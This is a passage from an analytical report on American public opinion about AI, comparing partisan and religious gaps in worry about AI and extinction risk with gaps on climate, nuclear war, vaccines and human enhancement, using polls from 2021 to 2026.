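On all four questions, Republicans became less worried or sceptical and Democrats more so. On Pew's daily-life question, concern fell 9 points among Republicans and rose 5 among Democrats, a swing of 14 points. These shifts almost cancelled out in the overall figure. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) puts the share of all adults who were more concerned than excited at 52 percent in 2023, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent again in 2026.

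The Ipsos comparison is weaker because Ipsos used an opt-in sample in 2023 and a probability sample in 2026. That change might have shifted the gap by several points, but Pew kept the same panel and found movement in the same direction.

Polls that asked new questions in the autumn of 2026 found even wider gaps. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, based on AP-NORC's late-September probability sample of 2,140 adults. If each party had 700 to 850 people in the sample, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is 6 or 7 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in the same month.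 In early October, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that Republicans viewed AI more favourably than the public as a whole.

By contrast, a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey found in July 2026 that 84 percent of Republicans, 85 percent of Democrats and 87 percent of independents saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. The university called AI a "relatively nonpartisan issue".

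The low threshold explains some of the difference from YouGov's result. The Wisconsin figure included anyone who saw AI as somewhat risky, while YouGov's included only people who thought the risks very serious. But if worry followed a bell curve in each party, YouGov's gap of 53 to 29 percent would mean that the average Democrat was about 0.6 standard deviations more worried than the average Republican. At Wisconsin's lower threshold, that difference should still have produced a gap of about 15 points.

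The actual gap was 1 point, so either the two surveys measured different attitudes or the parties differed mainly in intensity, with nearly everyone seeing some risk but many more Democrats than Republicans seeing a grave one. The AP-NORC result fits the second explanation fairly well, because a majority of Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast.

### Other explanations for the reversal

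The reversal matches what the theory predicts, but other things also changed between 2023 and 2026, including how concern varied by age. McClain and Park report that between 2023 and 2025, concern rose from 42 to 47 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 52 percent among those aged 50 to 64. Young people lean Democratic, so this shift could have moved the party figures without any cue.

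Age differences between the parties explain little of the swing. This estimate assumes that 16 percent of Republicans are under 30, 30 percent are 30 to 49, 28 percent are 50 to 64 and 26 percent are 65 or over, and that the matching figures for Democrats are 21, 35, 22 and 22 percent. If people of the same age worried equally whatever their party, Republicans would have led Democrats in worry by about 1.5 points in 2023 and 0.6 points in 2025, so age would explain about 1 point of the 14-point swing.

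The parties also gained and lost supporters, and Trump may have attracted people who liked technology. To explain the change among Republicans, though, the newcomers would have to be very unusual. If they made up a fifth of Republicans in 2025 and the other four-fifths had stayed at 59 percent, only 14 percent of the newcomers could have been more concerned than excited:

0.80 × 59 + 0.20 × 14 = 50 percent

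A better rival explanation is that people worry more when the other party holds the White House. Republicans worried more than Democrats under Biden and less under Trump. This almost certainly explains much of the change in confidence in the government, where the party gap swung by 29 points. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, according to Anderson and Bishop. Those answers probably reflect opinions of each government more than opinions of AI.

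The change of president explains less of the change in confidence in companies, since no president runs them, although Democrats may by then have associated AI companies with Trump. The Washington Times reports a similar change in the Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations. Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans were much more positive. The newspaper's claim that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of the companies seems too strong, since about a third of Democrats in Pew's survey did not express low confidence in them.

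Evidence from Trump's first term also suggests that partisan views of AI don't simply depend on who is in office. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than otherwise similar Republicans, even though Trump was president. He had said much less about AI then, so cues explain the difference between his two terms more easily than dislike of the president alone.

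### Experiments with party labels

Only an experiment can separate the effect of a politician's cue from everything else that happened. In the simplest version, researchers would tell a random half of respondents that Trump opposes slowing AI down, tell the other half nothing, and then ask everyone about the pace of AI development.

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) used a design similar to this in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*. In late June 2024 they recruited 1,485 Republicans, 1,489 Democrats and 1,477 independents through Prolific. They randomly assigned people in each group to read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates, or to read nothing. They then asked about an immediate, temporary ban on developing, training and using powerful AI systems.

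Democrats who read about deception became more supportive of a ban, whichever party's candidates were responsible. As the researchers had expected, neither Democrats nor Republicans thought less of their own party for deceiving voters. Loyalty affected how people judged their own party, but it did not determine what Democrats thought about AI.

This is some evidence against a strong effect of party labels, but the labels were attached to misconduct, not to a policy. A Democrat who learns that a Republican candidate faked a video learns nothing about what Democratic leaders want to do about AI. With about 500 people from each party in each condition, the same design could detect a cue that moved opinion by more than about 6 points.

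In the group that read nothing, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats supported the ban, a gap well above the margin of error of about 6 points. Republicans in this sample were therefore still more cautious than Democrats eight months after Biden's order. The researchers did not try to make the sample representative, and supporting a ban is different from being concerned, but the result suggests that Biden's order alone did not reverse the gap. Most of the change probably came later, during the 2024 campaign or after Trump's return.

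### Limits on the leaders' influence

More than half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast even after Trump had spoken against slowing it down. In the spring of 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 75 percent of adult citizens wanted more regulation of AI, 9 percent wanted no change and 4 percent wanted less. If Republicans were about a third of the sample, at most about four in ten of them wanted no change or less regulation, even if no Democrat or independent did. Thirty-one percent favoured federal action to block state AI laws, 40 percent opposed it and 30 percent were not sure.

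Party cues depend on trust, and neither party had much on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that only about half of Republicans and Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it. Roughly three in ten in each party trusted neither party.

Pollsters could not even agree on which party had the advantage:

| Poll, 2026 | Which party voters or adults preferred on AI |
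|---|---|
| NBC News, March | Republicans 20%, Democrats 19% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | Small Republican lead |
| Rasmussen Reports, September | Significant Democratic lead |
| AP-NORC, September | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21% |

*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported the Siena result a week before Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported the opposite. In the NBC News poll, 33 percent thought neither party was good at dealing with AI and 24 percent thought the parties were about the same. When more than half of voters prefer neither party, small differences in wording can easily change which party leads.

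### Concern about extinction

Fear of extinction changed more than general concern did. The share of Americans in YouGov's polls who were concerned about AI ending the human race fell from 46 percent in April 2023 to 36 percent by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, while Pew's measure of general concern had barely changed. YouGov (2025) then recorded a rise from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent in June, slightly more than chance would readily explain.

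These totals cannot reveal whether the parties moved apart, because opposite changes in the two parties would largely cancel out.

In February 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race. The question did not name AI, but it is the closest recent one with results by party. Forty-six percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned. The margin of error on that 9-point gap is about 6 or 7 points, so Democrats were probably more worried. In the summer of 2023, YouGov and AIPI had found the parties within 3 points of each other on threats to humanity from AI.

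The comparison is loose because a respondent who thought of nuclear weapons or an engineered virus would have given the same answer as one who thought of AI, and because Democrats may have been more pessimistic in general under Trump. The gap is less than half the size of the gaps on the speed of AI and the seriousness of its risks. The theory predicts a smaller gap on a subject about which party leaders had said little, but the difference in wording could also explain it.

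Republicans and Democrats still agreed on keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll thought this should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and answers were similar across the two parties. More Republicans thought competition with China was important, and more Democrats thought limiting environmental harm was. Political leaders had argued about both of those issues, but no prominent politician favoured losing control of AI.

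Politicians also had little to gain from making extinction a campaign issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026 in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. Because 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly, only about 2 percent did both. That is about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the share among other voters.

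## How do these splits compare with those on other threats and technologies?

By the standards of American politics, Republicans and Democrats differed little over AI as an existential threat in 2023. In the May Reuters/Ipsos poll, they were 8 points apart on AI and the future of humankind, but 22 points apart on gun violence and 29 on immigration. In other polls, the gap on climate change exceeded 50 points. Religious differences were also larger on some other technologies. The gap between White evangelicals and other White Protestants on gene editing and brain implants was wider than the gap between evangelicals and other Christians in either AI poll.

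### Other worries in the same poll

Comparisons within one poll are the most reliable, because the same people answered every question in the same week and any fault in the sample affects all the answers. Ipsos asked respondents how concerned they were about five things, using the same scale for each. The table gives the percentage who were very or somewhat concerned. A positive gap means Republicans were more concerned.

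| Worry | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap | Gap on "very concerned" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surge of immigration | 83 | 54 | +29 | +39 |
| Increased use of AI | 75 | 69 | +6 | +5 |
| The 2024 presidential election | 81 | 78 | +3 | +4 |
| The US defaulting on its debt | 71 | 74 | −3 | −8 |
| Gun violence against oneself or one's family | 57 | 79 | −22 | −21 |

The immigration question mentioned the end of Title 42, a pandemic-era rule that let officials quickly turn migrants away at the border. The change was in the news that week, which may have widened the gap.

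The 6-point gap on AI is much closer to the gaps on the election and the debt than to those on immigration and guns. The 8-point gap on the future of humankind comes from a scale of agreement, so it is best compared with gaps on other agree-or-disagree statements. Some of those gaps were much larger. Eighty-two percent of Republicans and 26 percent of Democrats agreed that spending proposed by Democrats was reckless and unnecessary, a gap of 56 points. The gap was 21 points on whether trickle-down economics had ever worked in America.

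A minor cause can produce a partisan gap of 7 or 8 points. Ipsos asked people what they feared if the government defaulted. Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about financial harm to their families, at 82 percent each, and almost equally concerned about a recession. But 87 percent of Republicans were concerned about runaway inflation and a worthless dollar, compared with 80 percent of Democrats. Republicans often criticised President Biden over inflation, which may be enough to explain the difference.

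On guns and immigration, the party that worried more was also more supportive of policies to address the issue, but this was not the case for AI. Democrats were more worried about guns, and 87 percent of them were more likely to back a candidate who supported stricter gun laws, compared with 48 percent of Republicans. Republicans were more worried about immigration, and 91 percent of them were more likely to back a candidate who wanted tougher border measures, compared with 62 percent of Democrats. Republicans were also more worried about AI, but Democrats were more supportive of penalising companies that replaced workers with it.

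### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is a closer comparison because it could also kill enormous numbers of people. In polls about Russia's nuclear weapons, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, the reverse of the Reuters/Ipsos result on AI.

In a Golden/TIPP poll from early 2023, about 75 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans were concerned that the war in Ukraine would turn nuclear, according to The Daily BS's *Americans Worried Russia-Ukraine War May Turn Nuclear* (2023). RMG Research surveyed 1,000 registered voters between 31 January and 2 February and found that 68 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans were concerned that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, according to *Americans Concerned About Ukraine Escalation* (2023) by America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group. With about 350 voters from each party, a 7-point gap would be roughly as large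 as its margin of error, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Both questions were about the war in Ukraine. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 75 percent of Democrats but only 50 percent of Republicans said they were more likely to support a candidate who would continue military aid to Ukraine. Some of the Democrats' concern may therefore have been about what would happen to Ukraine rather than about a threat to humanity.

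The partisan gap on nuclear weapons was wider two years later. Mahoning Matters' *Are Americans worried about Russia using nuclear weapons?* (2025) reports that in June 2025, with Donald Trump back in office, 75 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans were concerned that Russia might use them. The newspaper called this "agreement across the political spectrum", since most people in each party were concerned, which is possible with a gap of 22 points as well as one of 8.

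### AI among the causes of extinction

When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction in April 2023, AI came fifth in the share of people who were at least somewhat concerned:

| Cause | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| A pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| An act of God | 42% |
| An asteroid impact | 37% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% |
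| An alien invasion | 25% |

AI ranked lower on likelihood. Forty-four percent of respondents thought it was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, compared with 36 percent for infertility and 25 percent for aliens. Seventeen percent were not concerned about any of the nine causes.

AI ranked lower on a different list in March 2023, when the British research firm Public First asked Americans about seven dangers over the next 50 years. AI Impacts reports that 56 percent were worried about AI, but that it came sixth for worry and last for the risk that it would lead to a breakdown of civilisation.

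The age split on AI resembled those on the more speculative threats. In YouGov's poll, younger adults were more concerned than older ones about AI, asteroids, aliens, infertility and climate change, by roughly similar margins. Older Americans worried about nuclear weapons as much as younger ones did, perhaps because they had lived through decades of the Cold War.

An earlier British poll breaks down the likely causes of extinction by vote, though British parties are only a loose guide to American ones. YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults that January to choose up to three likely causes of extinction:

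| Cause | Conservative voters | Labour voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 44% | 47% | −3 |
| Climate change | 30% | 61% | −31 |
| A pandemic | 30% | 30% | 0 |

Climate change split voters sharply, but the other two causes barely did, even though the country had argued about a pandemic for almost two years.

The same poll also asked what kind of cause was most likely. YouGov reports that 31 percent of Conservative voters and 22 percent of Labour voters chose a technological one, such as AI or nuclear weapons. That looks like greater fear of technology on the right. But 44 percent of Conservatives and 63 percent of Labour voters chose an environmental cause, which left fewer Labour voters to choose anything else. Among those who did not choose the environment, the order reverses:

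Conservative voters: 31 ÷ (100 − 44) ≈ 55 percent chose technology

Labour voters: 22 ÷ (100 − 63) ≈ 59 percent chose technology

The apparent Conservative lead on technology was therefore mostly a by-product of the gap on climate change. American questions that make people choose between AI and other threats could produce a misleading gap on AI in the same way. In August 2025, when YouGov let 1,128 Americans pick up to three likely causes, 34 percent chose climate change, which was again near the top, and 55 percent chose nuclear war.

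### Technologies that split the parties

Climate change is the standard example of a threat that people judge along party lines. In a Pew Research Center survey from the spring of 2022, 78 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans called it a major threat to the country. Pew also found that year that 32 percent of evangelical Protestants attributed global warming mostly to human activity, compared with 53 percent of all adults. Pew's researchers thought this difference had more to do with evangelicals' politics than with their theology.

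Nuclear power splits the parties less, and in the other direction. In 2023, 67 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats told Pew they favoured building more nuclear plants. Many Americans distrust genetically modified food, but Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers when Pew asked in 2016 whether it was worse for people's health than other food.

The party gap on requiring measles vaccination for public school grew from 7 points to 28 between 2019 and 2023, although doctors had been giving the vaccine for half a century. In 2019, 79 percent of Republicans and 86 percent of Democrats supported the requirement for healthy children. By March 2023, after the fight over COVID-19 vaccines, Republican support had fallen to 57 percent, while Democratic support was 85 percent. A small party gap on AI in 2023 might therefore not stay small.

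There was already a moderate party gap in concern about AI in general before ChatGPT. For *AI and Human Enhancement*, Rainie, Funk and colleagues (2022) surveyed 10,260 adults from Pew's probability-based panel in November 2021. Forty-five percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. This 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 3 points.

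Few of those people had extinction in mind. When Rainie and colleagues asked the more concerned group for their main reason, 19 percent mentioned lost jobs and 16 percent surveillance, hacking or privacy. Only 8 percent mentioned AI becoming too powerful and outsmarting people.

The parties were much further apart on government regulation. Rainie and colleagues asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating a technology or not far enough. The table shows the percentage who worried more that it would go too far.

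| Technology | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic exoskeletons for manual work | 67 | 33 | +34 |
| Driverless cars | 59 | 29 | +30 |
| Brain implants for faster thinking | 62 | 34 | +28 |
| Social media algorithms that find false information | 56 | 34 | +22 |

Exoskeletons (wearable frames that help people lift heavy loads) produced the widest partisan gap, though most people had never heard of them. People could answer based on their existing views on regulation. The smallest gap was on algorithms that look for false information. Eighty-four percent of Republicans had little or no confidence that social media companies would use those algorithms appropriately, compared with 63 percent of Democrats. Some Republicans may therefore have wanted the government to restrain the companies, even though they usually prefer less regulation.

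### Technologies that separate the religious from the secular

Religion has less influence on attitudes to science than people often assume. Cary Funk, who directed Pew's research on science, told a newspaper that "only a handful" of scientific issues showed strong religious patterns. *How religious commitment affects people's reactions to medical advancements*, in Bryan County News, identifies one exception as human enhancement, the use of technology to give healthy people new abilities. But in 2013, religious people had differed only slightly from everyone else on another use of medicine, treatments that would greatly prolong life.

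The 2021 Pew survey is the best evidence on enhancement. Half the sample, 5,107 people, answered questions about computer chips in the brain for faster thinking, edits to an embryo's genes to prevent disease, and exoskeletons with built-in AI. Pew asked whether widespread use of each would be "meddling with nature" and cross a line, or would be no different from other ways people try to better themselves.

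Pew Research Center's *Highly religious Americans more skeptical of human enhancements such as brain implants* (2022) groups respondents by religious commitment, measured by how often they pray and attend services and how important religion is to them. Eighty-one percent of the most committed thought brain implants crossed a line, compared with 50 percent of the least committed. Twenty-six percent of the most committed saw gene editing as no different from other forms of self-improvement, compared with 64 percent of the least committed. These figures leave out the 56 percent of people with a middle level of commitment.

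The religious split was similar on a plainer question without the phrase "meddling with nature," which might seem to invite a religious answer. Sixty-eight percent of the most religiously committed called widespread brain implants a bad idea for society, compared with 44 percent of the least committed. For gene editing, the shares were 46 and 20 percent.

The groups closest to those in the AI polls are denominational. This table shows the percentage who thought each technology crossed a line:

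| Group | Brain implants | Gene editing |
|---|---|---|
| White evangelical Protestants | 79 | 72 |
| White Protestants who are not evangelical | 67 | 54 |
| Black Protestants | 68 | 57 |
| Catholics | 64 | 51 |
| No religious affiliation | 52 | 40 |
| Atheists | 39 | 28 |

White evangelicals were 12 points above other White Protestants on brain implants and 18 points above on gene editing. The margin of error on each gap is about 8 points, so both gaps are probably real. Evangelicals had no such lead over other Christians in Morning Consult's April 2023 poll on AI.

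The gap between Christians and people with no religion looks more similar in the two surveys. In Morning Consult's poll, Christians were 14 points more likely than people with no religion to be very concerned about an existential threat from AI. On brain implants, Catholics were 12 points above people with no affiliation, and Protestants as a whole were 20 points above.

Party cannot easily explain this. Black Protestants mostly vote for Democrats, but they were 16 points more likely than people with no religious affiliation to think brain implants crossed a line. They were also the group most wary of exoskeletons with built-in AI, which 55 percent of them thought crossed a line, compared with 47 percent of White evangelicals.

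White evangelicals seem to stand out for objecting to changes to the human body, especially before birth. Implants and gene editing change the person, whereas an exoskeleton can be taken off and a chatbot doesn't alter the body. Abortion politics had also made embryos a familiar moral subject. If this explanation is right, evangelicals would differ from other groups when pollsters ask whether it is acceptable to alter people, and much less when they ask whether a machine might endanger everyone. Their expectations about the end of the world could still raise or lower their concern about that danger.

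Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was an earlier technology that was new and that few people understood. Dietram Scheufele and colleagues compared surveys from the United States and Europe in a 2009 paper in *Nature Nanotechnology*. Fewer than a third of Americans considered nanotechnology morally acceptable, compared with more than half of people in Britain, France and Germany. Acceptance was lower in more religious countries, even after the researchers allowed for differences in scientific output and education. They also reported that recognising the benefits of nanotechnology did less to raise support for it among religious people. However, a pattern across countries may not hold between individuals, and considering a technology morally unacceptable is different from considering it dangerous.

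### Cultural cognition

Cultural cognition is the theory that people judge risks in line with the values of the groups they belong to. It would explain why opinions on guns, vaccines and the climate line up with one another even though the facts about each are unrelated. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed the theory with the psychologist Paul Slovic and others, building on work from the 1980s by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky.

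Kahan and his colleagues place people on two scales. One runs from hierarchy, the view that rank and authority should shape society, to egalitarianism. The other runs from individualism, the view that people should look after themselves without interference, to communitarianism. The scales are supposed to measure something more basic than party, though hierarchical individualists tend to be Republicans and egalitarian communitarians tend to be Democrats.

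The argument then goes in three steps. First, a danger acquires a social meaning. Accepting that the climate is in peril, for example, means accepting that industry needs restraint. Second, this gives people who admire industry a reason to doubt the danger, and people who resent industry's power a reason to believe in it. Third, one person's opinion makes no difference to the climate but may lose that person the respect of friends, so it makes sense for each person to reason towards the group's view, even if the results are bad for everyone.

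A 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans supports the theory. Kahan and colleagues found that people with the most scientific knowledge and the best numerical skills were the most divided over climate change. If ignorance caused the dispute, they should have been the least divided.

Their nanotechnology experiment, published in 2009, is closer to the case of AI. Most of the more than 1,800 participants had heard little or nothing about the subject. Those who received no further information did not divide by cultural values, but among those who read a short, balanced account of the possible risks and benefits, hierarchical individualists became more favourable and egalitarian communitarians less so. By analogy, party gaps on AI could have been small in early 2023 because people had not yet learned enough to disagree.

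The theory predicts less accurately which side would worry. AI is the product of large private companies, so hierarchical individualists should have defended it, as they defend nuclear power. That fits the greater worry among Democrats in 2026, but not the greater worry among Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll or in 2021, when Republicans were 14 points more likely to be concerned about AI in daily life.

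A defender of the theory could reply that Republicans at the time associated AI with social media companies, which they accused of silencing conservatives. Their low confidence in those companies' algorithms makes this plausible. But the reply exposes a weakness in the theory, which predicts a direction only after someone has decided what a technology means to each group. Once the polls are in, it is easy to choose a meaning that fits them. The effect of that meaning is also hard to separate from the influence of party leaders, who often shape what a technology means to their supporters.

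The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that cultural values of this kind explained only a small part of the variation in how people perceive risks, often less than a tenth. Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge, has argued that the theory's measures overlap with political ideology. If questions about values are partly about government, the answers can be expected to predict attitudes to regulation.

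Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand further objected in 2020 that two people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they already disagreed about which sources to trust, even if neither wants to protect their standing in a group. Experiments that give both sides the same text, as the nanotechnology study did, cannot easily distinguish between these explanations.

### The place of AI in 2023

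The last column of the table gives each gap in standard deviations, assuming a bell curve as before, so that gaps can be compared even when the overall shares differ. For the future of humankind, 67 and 59 percent correspond to points 0.44 and 0.23 standard deviations above the mean, a gap of 0.21. A subject counts as divided if the gap is at least 0.3, an arbitrary cutoff. A positive gap means the group named first had the higher share.

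| Subject | Groups compared | Shares | Gap in points | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Divided by party** | | | | |
| Climate change is a major threat, 2022 | Republicans, Democrats | 23%, 78% | −55 | −1.51 |
| Schools should require measles vaccination, 2023 | Republicans, Democrats | 57%, 85% | −28 | −0.86 |
| Concerned about a surge of immigration, 2023 | Republicans, Democrats | 83%, 54% | +29 | +0.85 |
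| Concerned about gun violence, 2023 | Republicans, Democrats | 57%, 79% | −22 | −0.63 |
| Favour more nuclear plants, 2023 | Republicans, Democrats | 67%, 50% | +17 | +0.44 |
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2021 | Republicans, Democrats | 45%, 31% | +14 | +0.37 |
| **Divided by religion** | | | | |
| Brain implants cross a line, 2021 | Protestants, no affiliation | 72%, 52% | +20 | +0.53 |
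| Gene editing crosses a line, 2021 | White evangelicals, other White Protestants | 72%, 54% | +18 | +0.48 |
| Very concerned about an existential threat from AI, April 2023 | Christians, no religion | 38%, 24% | +14 | +0.40 |
| Brain implants cross a line, 2021 | White evangelicals, other White Protestants | 79%, 67% | +12 | +0.37 |
| **Barely divided** | | | | |
| Strongly agree that AI may risk the future of humankind, May 2023 | Evangelicals, other Christians | 32%, 24% | +8 | +0.24 |
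| Agree that AI may risk the future of humankind, May 2023 | Republicans, Democrats | 67%, 59% | +8 | +0.21 |
| Concerned about the 2024 presidential election, May 2023 | Republicans, Democrats | 81%, 78% | +3 | +0.11 |
| Very concerned about an existential threat from AI, April 2023 | Evangelicals, other Christians | 36%, 40% | −4 | −0.11 |
| Concerned about a debt default, May 2023 | Republicans, Democrats | 71%, 74% | −3 | −0.09 |
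| Concerned about an existential threat from AI, April 2023 | Republicans, Democrats | 64%, 66% | −2 | −0.05 |

AI appears in all three parts of the table because how its splits compare with others depends on what people were judging and which groups are compared. Worry about AI as an existential threat differed little by party, as did worry about the 2024 election and the debt default. Even the Reuters/Ipsos gap, the largest party gap on this subject in 2023, was about a seventh of the gap on climate change. General unease about AI was more partisan, nearly as partisan as support for nuclear power.

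The religious divide on AI was between Christians and people with no religion, similar to the divide on brain implants. This comparison is less certain than the one by party because it rests on a single online poll, while three pollsters besides Ipsos found little or no party gap.
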